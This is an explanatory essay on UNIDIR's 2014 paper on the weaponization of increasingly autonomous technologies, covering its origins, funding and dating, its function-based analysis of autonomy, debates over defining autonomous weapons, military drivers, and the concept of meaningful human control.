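# UNIDIR's 2014 paper "Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies"

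## Who wrote the paper, when and why

UNIDIR's *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) is an eleven-page paper meant to help governments discuss autonomy in weapons. UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, is an autonomous institute within the UN, based in Geneva. An autonomous weapon, in the loosest common sense, is one that can select and attack a target without a person approving that particular attack. Governments had only begun discussing such weapons together in 2013. They had not agreed on a definition or even a name ("killer robots", "lethal autonomous robotics" and "supervised autonomy" were all in use), and UNIDIR thought they were "unsure of what they need to know" before they could set policy.

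### The institute, the treaty and the law

The General Assembly created UNIDIR in 1980. Under its statute, its tasks include promoting informed participation by all states in disarmament and assisting ongoing negotiations through objective and factual studies. The institute is small. In the annual report that the United Nations (2014) published that July, UNIDIR's Director listed five researchers and four senior fellows, and expected the UN's regular budget to cover only 84 per cent of the cost of the Director's own post. About 85 per cent of the institute's income was tied to particular projects. As a result, the Director wrote, a handful of donors with their own preferences largely steered the choice of research topics.

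UNIDIR wanted to help the talks held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty. Its purpose, according to Boulanin and Grip's chapter *Humanitarian arms control* in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, is to prohibit or restrict weapons that may be excessively injurious or have indiscriminate effects. The restrictions themselves are in separate protocols. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons like to cite Protocol IV because it banned blinding lasers pre-emptively in 1995. The treaty had 118 member states in November 2014, according to the *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal.

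The CCW belongs to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. That law obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from fighters, to refrain from attacks that would do civilians disproportionate harm, and to take precautions when they attack. It also applies long before anyone fires a weapon. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This check is known as a weapons review. UNIDIR cited it as the legal basis for its premise that governments have a responsibility to settle which uses of autonomy in weapons are legitimate. On that reading they need a view of their own whether or not the CCW ever produces a rule. (A British campaign group also goes by the name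 Article 36. It matters a good deal to the paper, and has nothing to do with carrying out weapons reviews.)

### How the subject reached the CCW

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report on the dangers of fully autonomous weapons, in November 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began work the following spring. In *Report on Activities*, the campaign's coordinator, Wareham (2014), dates the first multilateral discussion to 30 May 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, presented a report on lethal autonomous robots to the Human Rights Council. Twenty states responded, and several, including Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, wanted the CCW to take up the subject. Sixteen states supported that move in October at the General Assembly's committee on disarmament.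 The French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, who was about to chair the CCW's annual meeting, signalled there that he would propose a mandate.

The meeting adopted a mandate on 15 November 2013. It called experts together for informal talks from 13 to 16 May 2014 on "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The chair would then report to the next annual meeting "under his own responsibility". Campaigners celebrated, with some reason, since any one member could have blocked the decision. But the mandate committed states to very little. The experts had nothing to negotiate, and the report would bind nobody because it would be the chair's alone. The mandate also named the subject lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) without defining the term.

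Wareham says in one place that 86 governments attended in May and in another that 87 did. Either number was a record for a CCW meeting of this kind. Few of those governments had a national policy on the matter, and UNIDIR listed four responses already available to them.

The best-organised campaign was for a ban. In *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement by Mary Wareham, HRW*, Wareham (2014) told delegates on 13 May that 51 non-governmental organisations in 24 countries wanted a pre-emptive prohibition on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Austria proposed a moratorium at the May meeting, which would stop development temporarily without settling the matter. Spain answered that this was premature until states had jointly defined what the moratorium would cover, and France said it would hamper civilian research.

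Under national self-regulation, each state would set its own rules for development and deployment. The United States had done so in November 2012, when a Defense Department directive required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The last response was to wait and see, which suited governments that doubted whether the subject needed its own policy.

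Spain's objection to the moratorium also applies to a ban. Both require states to define what they are stopping, and in early 2014 states could not do that. Governments that preferred to wait, or to rely on their own rules, did not need a definition. When to define autonomous weapons was therefore a political question from the start, and UNIDIR's advice to leave definitions until later is the part of the paper most open to dispute.

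### The project and its experts

UNIDIR had been working on the subject before the CCW adopted its mandate. On 23 May 2013, a week before Heyns spoke to the Human Rights Council, it held a seminar on lethal autonomous robots to bring together human rights and disarmament specialists. It held a briefing that autumn on the margins of the General Assembly's disarmament committee. From 3 to 5 December, UNIDIR and the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights convened experts on armed drones and robots in Divonne, France.

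The project itself was called "The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies". According to the Director's next annual report, published in July 2015 (United Nations, 2015), its first phase ran from November 2013 to January 2015 and covered four topics: ways to frame multilateral discussions, meaningful human control, ethics and social values, and autonomy at sea. Each topic became a short paper, and *Framing Discussions* was the first in the series. UNIDIR chose the word "technologies" as the broadest term it could find to cover robots, machines, weapons and weapon systems. The work continued well after the first phase, and by 2021 UNIDIR counted fifteen in-depth studies on the subject.

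The governments of the Netherlands and Switzerland paid for the project. Switzerland was one of the states that had asked for the subject to go to the CCW, and the Netherlands had first spoken publicly about it in October 2013. Dutch contributions to UNIDIR as a whole rose from $92,259 in 2013 to $394,737 in 2014, and Swiss contributions rose from $124,403 to $277,407. The accounts list contributions by country, not by project, so the amount that went to this project is unknown. The paper doesn't read as a brief for either government's position, and UNIDIR took sole responsibility for the views in it. But given how the institute was funded, the project suggests that the two governments wanted the Geneva talks to be better informed.

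The paper names no individual author. The citation on its web page credits UNIDIR's "Security and Technology Programme", which must be a later label, since the Director's 2014 report places the project in a programme called "security and society" and lists no programme of the other name. The paper does list the eleven members of its expert group, who included Heyns, Richard Moyes and Kristian Hammond. Two other specialists gave further advice, and students from the University of Essex did background research. The group had expertise in human rights, humanitarian law, ethics, artificial intelligence, defence, military strategy and the design of evidence-based policy. UNIDIR wanted people from fields that seldom met to work from shared understandings.

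Three of them visibly influenced the text. Hammond, a computer scientist, had written an unpublished note, "Autonomous Agents", on which UNIDIR based its list of the variables that make up autonomy. Moyes came from the group Article 36, which had coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for the idea that people must keep real, not merely nominal, control over individual attacks. UNIDIR took several of its closing questions from that group's work. Heyns had put the subject before the Human Rights Council, and in the paper's closing pages UNIDIR asks states to consider the right to life and human dignity as well as humanitarian law.

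UNIDIR consulted Moyes, an advocate of meaningful human control whose organization, Article 36, belonged to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. UNIDIR's description of meaningful human control as a potentially useful approach is therefore poor evidence that people outside the campaign had reached the same view independently. The paper is also not a consensus statement, since UNIDIR thanked the experts for their contributions but did not claim that they had agreed on a text.

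### What UNIDIR wanted the paper to do

UNIDIR's project aimed to supply insights and conceptual frameworks that would help policymakers think, discuss and decide better for themselves. UNIDIR said it did not intend to offer "specific policy recommendations", and the paper doesn't argue for a ban, a moratorium, self-regulation or waiting. But UNIDIR did advise states on procedure. It told them which questions to take up early and which to leave, and warned them against several habits of speech that delegations had already adopted. This advice affects policy even though it doesn't name an outcome.

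The paper opens with the common picture of a spectrum that runs from remote control at one end to full autonomy at the other, and explains why the picture soon stops being useful. Four "considerations" make up the body of it:

1. Consider the variables that go into any judgement about autonomy, such as how predictable a system is and where it may operate.
2. Consider the drivers: why armed forces want more autonomy, and how far civilian industry is pushing the technology along regardless.
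3. Move the discussion away from technology and innovation, towards whether a use is acceptable and what its longer-term consequences would be.
4. Take care over how to define the area of concern.

UNIDIR left definitions until last, in keeping with its own advice, though a treaty lawyer would probably begin with them. It gave its reason for waiting in the first consideration: states that first work out which functions worry them, and in what conditions, will write a better definition later if they turn out to need one. Under the fourth, UNIDIR asks whether certain terms are helpful. One is "lethal", since a machine might also fire rubber bullets. Others are "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, which mean that a person must approve a machine's action, can only supervise and stop it, or plays no part. Meaningful human control comes up only at the end of this part, in two short paragraphs and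 a few questions. UNIDIR then looks ahead briefly and raises a question it thought states should already be asking: if a weapon system were able to do something, would we want it to?

### When it came out

Both the paper and its entry in UNIDIR's (2023) list of publications on autonomous weapons and military AI, where it is the earliest of 25 items, are dated only 2014. A more precise date has to be inferred from other evidence, and it affects what one can say about the paper's role in the May talks.

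UNIDIR cannot have finished the paper before the end of March 2014, because the text cites an expert meeting that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held from 26 to 28 March. The series' second paper, UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), dates the first to May 2014. According to the Director's report of July 2014, the expert group met a second time on 19 and 20 May, and the first paper "was subsequently released". If both sources are right, the first paper appeared between 20 and 31 May, at least four days after the CCW meeting closed.

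The Director's dates may be unreliable. The same report puts the expert group's first meeting on 19 and 20 March, but the paper describes a three-day meeting. The report also puts UNIDIR's annual space security conference on 19 and 20 April, which was Easter weekend. A year later, the new Director's report moved the conference to 19 and 20 March, the same days as the expert meeting. Someone seems to have mixed up the entries, though a small institute could have run two events at once. The experts certainly met in March, because the ICRC's *Meeting of States Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a statement from that November, also mentions a UNIDIR meeting in March, but the exact days are uncertain. Even so, the paper could have come out before the talks only if the Director got both a date and the order of events wrong in a report written within weeks of them.

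The text reads as though UNIDIR wrote it before 13 May. It refers to CCW meetings that "will offer States an opportunity" to voice their concerns, and it quotes nothing said at the May meeting. It cites Article 36's November 2013 memorandum for CCW delegates but not the group's further briefing for May 2014. The second paper cites both documents, along with the ICRC's statement of 13 May and the chair's report. UNIDIR most likely drafted the first paper between late March and early May and released it in the second half of May.

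The available evidence does not show that UNIDIR prepared the paper for the May meeting or handed it out there. UNIDIR's stated aim was more general: to advance "the nascent multilateral discussion". The Director's 2015 report gives the project's dates and topics but no release date, and it does not mention distribution to delegates. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that followed the talks, lists the ICRC's report on its March meeting among the documents on its page *CCW 2014 Meeting of Experts on autonomous weapons*, but does not list UNIDIR's paper. This is only weak evidence against a link to the May meeting, because the page may be incomplete.

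Kerstin Vignard, one of the eleven experts, delivered UNIDIR's statement to the meeting on the opening morning, 13 May, in the general exchange of views. Boulanin and Grip report that she invited delegations to concentrate on the critical functions that worried them, such as selecting targets and deciding to use force, and so avoid a discussion based purely on levels of technology. This is the argument of the paper's first consideration, so delegates heard the core of it on the first day of the talks, probably a week or more before they could read the paper. In its own statement that day, *Autonomous weapons* (2014), the ICRC presented highlights from its March meeting.

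## Autonomy as a property of functions, not of whole weapons

UNIDIR's argument, which delegates heard in outline on 13 May, starts from the familiar spectrum between remote control and full autonomy, with automatic and automated systems in between. UNIDIR placed armed forces' existing equipment towards the lower end and noted that some states had shown interest in moving further along. It did not say what separates "automatic" from "automated", or either from "autonomous". In its report on the March meeting, the ICRC (2014) recorded one speaker's view that an automatic system follows fixed rules, while an autonomous one reasons from probabilities and works out if, when and how to act. The same speaker expected future military systems to be hybrids of the two, which would make it hard to give each weapon a single place on the spectrum.

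### Where the spectrum breaks down

Experts classify the same weapon differently. The Royal Air Force described Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, as "fully autonomous". According to *Defining the Scope of Autonomy* (Marsh 2014), a Peace Research Institute Oslo policy brief that UNIDIR cited, the missile's radar searches for targets after launch, compares what it finds with a signature in its memory, and rejects cars, buses and buildings. That appears to make it an autonomous weapon by the definitions that Heyns and Human Rights Watch used. But the air force's description conflicted with the definition of its own ministry, because Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction", which Brimstone cannot do.

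Sometimes the dispute is about facts. C-RAM systems shoot down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Many reports described them as doing this automatically, while others insisted that a person was involved in every engagement.

UNIDIR also complained that people in the debate kept switching between discussing things (drones, robots), a characteristic (autonomy) and uses (defence, targeting, "kill decisions"). Writers made this worse by using the present tense for weapons that did not exist, so readers could not tell which weapons armies already had.

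Better drafting could fix much of that, but the spectrum would still not show *what* a weapon does autonomously. One weapon may steer itself to an area and then wait for a person to pick the target. Another may have a remote pilot but use software to find targets. Both would fall somewhere in the middle of the spectrum, although most people would worry about them for different reasons. UNIDIR's central claim is therefore that "autonomy is a characteristic of a technology, attached to a function or functions". People may be able to switch that autonomy on and off. The useful question is then which function is autonomous, and in what conditions.

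Some functions, such as navigation and transport, cause little concern. Target selection makes some governments uneasy, and the decision to use force worries them more. The ICRC called the sensitive functions "critical functions" and gave a fixed list of them, consisting of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. UNIDIR borrowed the phrase but used it more loosely, because it wanted states to name the functions that concerned them and then compare their answers. Wareham records that at the May meeting the ICRC told delegates that there was "no clear line" between automated and autonomous weapons and that they would do better to look at critical functions.

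### The seven variables

Naming the function is only half of the analysis, because the same function can be harmless in one setting and alarming in another. UNIDIR therefore proposed an initial set of seven variables, which it took from Hammond's note on autonomous agents:

- Goal-satisfying actions: the ability to make and follow plans. Does the goal come from orders or from the system itself, and does the system seek approval for a plan or simply carry it out?
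- Predictability: how well people can foresee what the system will do. It rises in simple surroundings, when fewer kinds of action are available, and under tighter control.
- Communication: how precise instructions must be, and how often the system is in contact. The vaguer the instruction, the more the system has to interpret.
- Depth of reasoning: how complicated an inference the system can make. Simple environments demand less of it.
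- Precision of sensors and capacity for synthesis: what the system can tell apart, and how well it combines different readings into one view of its surroundings.
- Bounds on location or operating environment: where people let the system work, and how complex that place is.
- Functions: the actions available to it, such as navigation, targeting or weapons release.

States would weigh these variables together to judge whether a given use of autonomy is acceptable, a process UNIDIR called an acceptability assessment. UNIDIR gave three brief examples without going through them variable by variable, so the table does this. The descriptions of the surroundings and the verdicts in the last row are UNIDIR's, and most other entries are inferences from what such systems do or would have to do.

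| Variable | Ship's close-in defence gun, such as Phalanx | Underwater system against sea mines | Highly autonomous weapon in a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-satisfying actions | People set the goal; once on, the gun fires without asking | People set the goal; the system may plan its own search | People give a broad objective; the system plans the attack |
| Predictability | High: few actions, familiar targets | Fairly high: surroundings change slowly | Low: situations arise that nobody tested |
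| Communication | Crew are close by but have very little time to step in | Infrequent, since contact under water is difficult | Links may fail; broad orders need interpreting |
| Depth of reasoning | Shallow: match incoming objects to stored signatures | Modest: search, and recognise a mine | Deep: notice surrender, weigh harm to civilians |
| Sensors and synthesis | Must pick out a fast missile over open water | Must tell mines from rocks and debris | Must tell fighters from civilians who may look alike |
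| Bounds on location | Stays on the ship, in uncluttered surroundings | Remote and uncluttered | Civilians, their buildings and military targets all mixed together |
| Functions | Detect, track, fire | Navigate, detect, perhaps destroy | Navigate, select targets, fire |
| UNIDIR's verdict | Accepted in practice | Acceptability might be high | Probably very different |

If the same ship's gun were moved beside a busy civilian airport, its radar, software and possible actions would stay the same, but its sensors would be less adequate and the weapon less predictable. Sensors that could pick out a missile over open water would now have to tell missiles from airliners, and the officers in charge would be less sure what the gun would fire at.

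Something similar happened with the Brimstone missile. In Afghanistan, according to Marsh, the rules of engagement required a person to monitor each attack until impact. A missile that chose its own target was no use there, so Britain ordered an urgent modification that let an operator guide it by laser. Over Libya in September 2011, British forces did use the autonomous radar seeker, firing 24 missiles at a convoy and destroying seven or eight vehicles. The comparison is imperfect because the kind of conflict also differed. Still, a permanent label of autonomous or not autonomous would have missed what mattered to Brimstone's users, which was whether the missile or an operator chose the target in a given operation.

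Governments can use this reasoning to reassure themselves about a new weapon as easily as to object to one, and two states used it to different ends at the May meeting. Norway, in *CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), distinguished the highly automatic weapons already in service, which operate within "tightly constrained spatial and temporal limits", from the future weapons it was worried about. Israel, in Wareham's account, argued that people could simplify a weapon's environment by restricting its territory, targets and tasks, and that states should judge each system case by case.

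Location is also the easiest variable to change after a weapon has passed its legal review. UNIDIR reported a concern that armed forces would introduce autonomous weapons in uncluttered places and gradually move them into complex ones, perhaps without a new review, and added that soldiers tend to modify equipment to get round its safety features. A participant at the ICRC meeting called this "function creep" or "mission creep".

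### How well the list works as a tool

Predictability, one of the seven variables, is largely a result of the others. UNIDIR explained it by the simplicity of the environment, the variety of actions available and the tightness of control, and observed under another heading that a system with limited reasoning will seem more predictable. Anyone who simply counted the favourable entries in the table would therefore count a simple environment twice. There is some reason to keep predictability on the list, since a commander or a lawyer needs to know whether a weapon will behave as expected, whatever the cause, but it would be clearer to present it as a result of the other variables.

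Increasing some variables could also make a weapon either more or less acceptable. Better sensors help a weapon distinguish civilians from fighters, and that ability tempts its owners to delegate more to it. Operating in a city requires deeper reasoning, but a speaker at the ICRC meeting warned that robots become less predictable as they gain decision-making power.

The omissions from UNIDIR's list are more surprising. To explain why close-in weapons arouse so little objection, UNIDIR pointed out that they are defensive, attack objects and not people, and operate in uncluttered surroundings. Only the surroundings are on its own list. The ICRC's participants listed nine factors that influence how much autonomy armed forces accept in existing weapons. These include the two that UNIDIR left out, the task (offensive or defensive) and the type of target, as well as the type of force, how people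 oversee the weapon, and how long it acts. The lists probably differ because they started from different subjects. Hammond's variables describe an artificial agent and are good for working out how autonomous it is, while the ICRC's nine describe a weapon in use and are more relevant to whether it is acceptable. UNIDIR treated the two questions as one, though it allowed that "perhaps other" variables might matter.

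UNIDIR also did not supply weights, thresholds or a rule for combining the entries. Two governments could fill in the table identically and still disagree about whether to deploy the weapon. In a footnote, UNIDIR said it did not want discussions of "endless permutations of variables"; it wanted states to be explicit about what they meant by autonomy. The list does help locate disagreements. People can argue indefinitely about whether C-RAM is "autonomous", but they can find out whether a person approves each shot.

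The paper gives thin evidence for its one firm verdict, that systems like Phalanx are acceptable. It treats the lack of much debate since the US Navy began using Phalanx in 1980 as proof. But the lack of debate may equally mean that few people outside the armed forces had thought about such systems, or that nobody had yet called them autonomous.

### Putting off the definition

UNIDIR advised states to put off setting categories and thresholds of autonomy for three reasons. It hoped that work on functions would improve any later definition. It also expected that agreeing on shared definitions would take a long time, particularly as incompatible ones already existed. Finally, a definition based on technical features would be easy to circumvent if adopted too early.

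The last reason is the strongest, and a definition that France proposed in 2016 illustrates it. France expected lethal autonomous weapons to have self-learning capabilities. As UNIDIR read the wording, a weapon that stopped learning before its deployment would count as merely automatic. A manufacturer could then escape the definition by freezing the software at the factory, and the weapon would still choose targets as before. Marsh foresaw that a state could similarly support a ban but set the threshold of autonomy so high that the ban affected nothing it wanted to deploy. He also found such a high threshold paradoxical. Campaigners object to autonomous weapons because machines cannot judge as people do, but a machine that met the British definition presumably could.

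At the May meeting, France and the United States called a definition premature because the weapons were still emerging and not yet in use. According to Boulanin and Grip, Austria and Germany wanted the meeting to produce a more substantive definition. Austria's position is uncertain, however, because Wareham's summary says it called the search for common definitions "premature" on the first day. Japan thought a common understanding should be the first step, while Russia cautioned against legal definitions at that stage. Sweden said autonomy exists on a continuum, which made any threshold hard to set.

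The states that wanted to delay defining autonomy already had their own ideas about it. France excluded existing automated and remotely controlled systems, and associated autonomy with a lack of human supervision, unpredictable actions and an ability to adapt. The United States told delegates that there were "no clean dividing lines", but in 2012 its Defense Department had defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Both governments resisted a *shared* definition, which could later have set the scope of a treaty. UNIDIR agreed that a shared definition should wait, but not because the technology had to develop first. Several of its examples had been in service for years.

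Delay is a problem for anyone who wants a prohibition because, as Marsh put it, the threshold would determine which systems a treaty banned and which stayed in use. Eight years later, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found twelve official definitions still competing. They argued that this made it hard to agree on rules for such weapons, or even to identify the ones to ban. An early attempt at agreement might still have failed, since they also attributed the lack of a common approach to political will and competing interests.

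UNIDIR's advice nevertheless went further than its argument supported. Technical definitions are the easiest to circumvent, and by 2014 a functional definition was available. Heyns had used almost the same words as the Defense Department, the ICRC had adopted a similar formula for its March meeting, and the Dutch delegation called such a weapon the "core of the matter" in May. States could have used that formula as a working definition without settling what to regulate. Focusing on functions could also lead directly to a rule. The Czech delegation suggested "strictly defined bans on certain operations", and said it could accept a ban on search-and-destroy missions with no person involved, but not a ban on air defence.

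### The trouble with "lethal"

The CCW had already included the contested word "lethal" in the name of its subject, "lethal autonomous weapons systems". UNIDIR questioned the word, and not only because of weapons that fire rubber bullets. It also asked whether states were concerned about autonomous weapons that attack only objects. It noted that a transport robot might kill by accident, or because its owners had fitted it with defensive weapons.

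France and the ICRC disagreed about the word "lethal" in May. Boulanin and Grip report that France thought it useful because it separated human targets from other targets. The ICRC replied that lethality is not a built-in property of a weapon, since it also depends on how people use the weapon and how vulnerable the victim is. The ICRC had the stronger argument about the word, because supposedly non-lethal weapons have killed people and an attack on a building can kill whoever is inside. But France's distinction is real. If the concern is that machines will choose people as targets, a definition could specify that explicitly instead of relying on "lethal", which doesn't mean that.

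Policing complicates the choice of a replacement for "lethal". UNIDIR expected autonomous technologies to spread to law enforcement and even peacekeeping, and urged governments to consider domestic use, although the CCW's mandate restricted wider discussion there. Ireland raised the same possibility in May. Amnesty International (2014), in a written statement of 30 May, supported a prohibition that would include less-lethal robotic weapons, both in and outside armed conflict. UNIDIR suggested "the use of force" or "use of weapons in attacks" as alternatives. In humanitarian law, an attack is an act of violence against an adversary in an armed conflict, so the second phrase would cover a gun that shoots at missiles but not a police robot that fires rubber bullets at a crowd.

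### UNIDIR's return to definitions in 2017

In 2016 the CCW's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts as a formal successor to the informal meetings, and asked it to consider a working definition. UNIDIR responded in 2017 with a German-funded primer, *Concerns, Characteristics and Definitional Approaches*. By then governments had produced their own definitions, which were so far apart that only some covered Phalanx. The American and ICRC definitions covered it because it selects and attacks targets without further intervention. The Swiss one did too, since it included any weapon that even partly replaces a person in tasks governed by humanitarian law. The French definition excluded Phalanx by requiring a total absence of human supervision, and the British one excluded it by still requiring an understanding of intent. The Dutch definition applied only to weapons that nobody can stop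 after launch, so it presumably excluded a gun that its crew can switch off.

UNIDIR sorted the proposed definitions by whether they described a technology, the role left to people, or the tasks handed to the machine. It criticized technical definitions more strongly than it had in 2014. It pointed out that an offensive and a defensive weapon may be physically identical and differ only in the conditions under which their owners let them fire. A definition based on tasks avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the state of technology, but UNIDIR now saw weaknesses in that approach too.

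One weakness of the functional approach is that the verb "select" is ambiguous. Suppose a person loads a library of target signatures and the missile looks for a match. If loading the library counts as selecting the target, hardly any weapon will ever count as autonomous, but a great many will if selection happens when the missile picks one object out of several. The functional approach therefore still requires drawing a line, though in a narrower and more useful place. Another weakness is that examining each component of a combined system separately would miss cases where several components may be able to select and attack a target together, even though none can do so alone.

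The primer also revised parts of the 2014 list. UNIDIR now wrote that connectivity is not a characteristic of autonomy in itself, because designers choose whether to include it and armed forces give poor communications as a reason for wanting autonomy. This removes part of the old "communication" variable but keeps the part about how much a system must interpret its orders. UNIDIR also separated predictability from reliability, which means consistently good performance, so a weapon that always fails in the same way is predictable but unreliable.

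To get the talks moving, UNIDIR proposed that states first define autonomous weapons broadly, then identify the problematic uses within that category, and only then decide what to do about them. This was meant to reassure governments that feared a broad definition would cast doubt on weapons they already owned. Delegates may still have struggled to agree on a definition without thinking about the decisions that would follow, and UNIDIR itself warned that the discussion would not be "value-neutral".

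In 2014 UNIDIR told states to start with functions, but in 2017 it advised them to agree first on the role they wanted people to keep, then identify the tasks in which autonomy might threaten that role, and consider technical features last.

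## From technology to human control

UNIDIR's second consideration is why anyone wanted a weapon's functions to be autonomous, since knowing which functions are autonomous doesn't explain this. UNIDIR then shifts its focus from machines to the people who use them.

### Why armed forces want autonomy

UNIDIR listed seven reasons for military interest in increasingly autonomous technologies. Armed forces wanted to project more force, put fewer of their own people at risk, give dirty and dangerous missions to machines, and spare soldiers dull or repetitive work. They also had shrinking budgets and expensive personnel. Machines were expected to make faster, more accurate and more predictable decisions for certain functions in specific environments. Some people also believed that autonomous weapons might eventually comply with humanitarian or human rights law better than soldiers do.

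Several of these are reasons to take people off the weapon itself, and a drone already does that. Its pilot is out of danger, it can stay up longer than a crewed aircraft, and its operators can watch for longer before deciding whether to use force. UNIDIR thought these advantages clear, but found the advantage of taking people out of the *decision* "less clear". A pilot at a distant base, for example, is no safer if software picks the target.

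The main argument for greater autonomy is that future wars will be too fast for human decisions. UNIDIR wanted much closer scrutiny of that claim. It suggested that people might accept a fixed system that responds to an incoming attack at superhuman speed as a last line of defence, but not one that launches attacks at that speed. It also questioned the savings expected from autonomy, because a force that replaces mechanics with software developers may need just as many people and will have to outbid private companies for them.

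In many armed forces, decisions were moving up the chain of command, because modern communications allowed it and a misjudged strike could be politically damaging. Giving a weapon authority to launch attacks would also go against that trend, and some strategists considered it risky and unnecessary.

The history of such weapons supported them up to a point. Paul Scharre, in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, a two-part article of July 2014, asked why so few existed when the technology was decades old. In the 1980s the US Navy had a missile that could search for Soviet ships over the horizon. It went out of service in the 1990s, reportedly because officers never had a good idea of where to fire it. Israel's Harpy, which loiters and destroys radars, selected its own targets, but its successor had a person in the loop. Scharre thought such weapons were rare because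 a person makes an expensive munition less likely to hit the wrong target or nothing at all. He saw one hard case, in which an enemy jams the radio link and the weapon must either keep to targets that people chose earlier or hunt for its own.

UNIDIR left jamming off its list of drivers, and its point about centralized command assumes that communications work. A former Pentagon official argued in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine had demonstrated the need for AI-enabled weapons because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. Remotely piloted aircraft depend on a radio link, and the weakness of that link became a reason to remove the pilot from the decision too. UNIDIR's distinction between removing the pilot from the aircraft and removing the pilot from the decision still holds, but the first step can create pressure for the second.

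Military interest has also expanded beyond the limited range of missions UNIDIR described in 2014, such as demining and guarding bases. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by December 2026 the Pentagon was setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. This is evidence of demand, but it doesn't settle UNIDIR's doubts about cost or political control.

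UNIDIR called civilian industry an "underappreciated" driver of autonomy. Companies were developing a wider range of autonomous applications than armed forces needed. UNIDIR also expected that living with such machines would change how much people trusted them. Events in 2026 bear out the point about industry, since the armed forces had come to rely on commercial technology, but in this case the Pentagon pressed for military use over a company's resistance. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon decided that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company.

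### The case against starting from technology

UNIDIR's third consideration is who chooses the subject of the debate. The paper quotes the historian David Edgerton, who wrote *The Shock of the Old* (2006), as saying that the agenda for discussing technology "is set by the promoters of new technologies". States that begin by discussing what a new weapon can do have accepted the promoters' terms and may overlook alternatives that are just as good.

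New weapons often give their first users an advantage, but it shrinks as others acquire them and find counter-measures. Strategy and politics decide most wars. Armies use old and new equipment side by side, although promoters of a new technology tend to present a choice between doing without it and converting to it fully. This mix causes problems such as improvised patches and untested interactions between systems. It also allows hybrids that combine the strengths of people and machines, which UNIDIR wanted states to explore.

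UNIDIR also saw the gradual spread of weapons into settings nobody had reviewed as one example of a general failure to foresee how people will use a technology. It complained that hardly anyone had studied whether these weapons would upset regional balances, provoke cyberattacks or encourage terrorism. Most of what was known about military interest in them came from a few countries, and UNIDIR wanted to hear from developing countries.

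If Edgerton is right that new weapons seldom transform war as much as their promoters predict, campaigners' warnings of a revolution in warfare deserve some of the same scepticism as arms manufacturers' claims. UNIDIR did not entirely follow its own advice, since most of its seven variables describe what a machine can do.

The paper closed with the question of whether we would *want* a weapon to do something if it were *able* to. The question is useful because experts disagreed about how advanced artificial intelligence was and when it would reach weapons, and it avoids that dispute by assuming the ability. Someone who objects that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters has to say whether they would still object to a machine that could. If not, their objection is to the current state of engineering; otherwise it rests on something else, perhaps the right to life or human dignity. The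 question leaves "we" undefined, though, and a defence ministry may not want the same things as the people who live within range of its weapons.

### The person in the loop

Once the question is what people should decide, it matters what their part in a decision involves. The usual terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop only indicate whether they have a part. Even in 2014, a decision to fire could depend on masses of data that machines had already processed and interpreted, yet UNIDIR thought many discussions assumed that a person in or on the loop would decide carefully.

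UNIDIR borrowed an example from Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for CCW delegates. An operator presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, and has no other information. The operator is in the loop, because no weapon fires until the button is pressed, but a length of wire could do the same job.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, used a similar example and compared it with a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot also depends entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds. But the pilot understands the missile, the possible targets and the wider situation well enough to judge whether to fire. So ignorance, more than reliance on machines, makes the operator's role meaningless. In real cases, people may understand a system only partly. In 2003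 the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots, and Scharre identified people's incomplete understanding of how the system worked as a major factor.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Calls for human control of weapons are older than the phrase "meaningful human control". One contributor to a 2010 declaration by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an expert group unconnected with the Red Cross, proposed a "Principle of Human Control" while working on it. The same contributor wrote ICRAC's essay *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*. The word "meaningful" came from Article 36's *Killer Robots*, a paper on British policy published in April 2013.

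A British defence minister had just promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 doctrine note from the same ministry described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without human approval. The note said this would be "entirely legal" if the system could be shown to apply the law properly. Article 36 pointed out that people would set some parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon, so promising human control without defining it excluded very little.

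The group therefore set out what control would need to include. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and those responsible must be accountable for the outcome. Control must also apply to individual attacks, because it would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out several attacks that each needed their own timely judgement.

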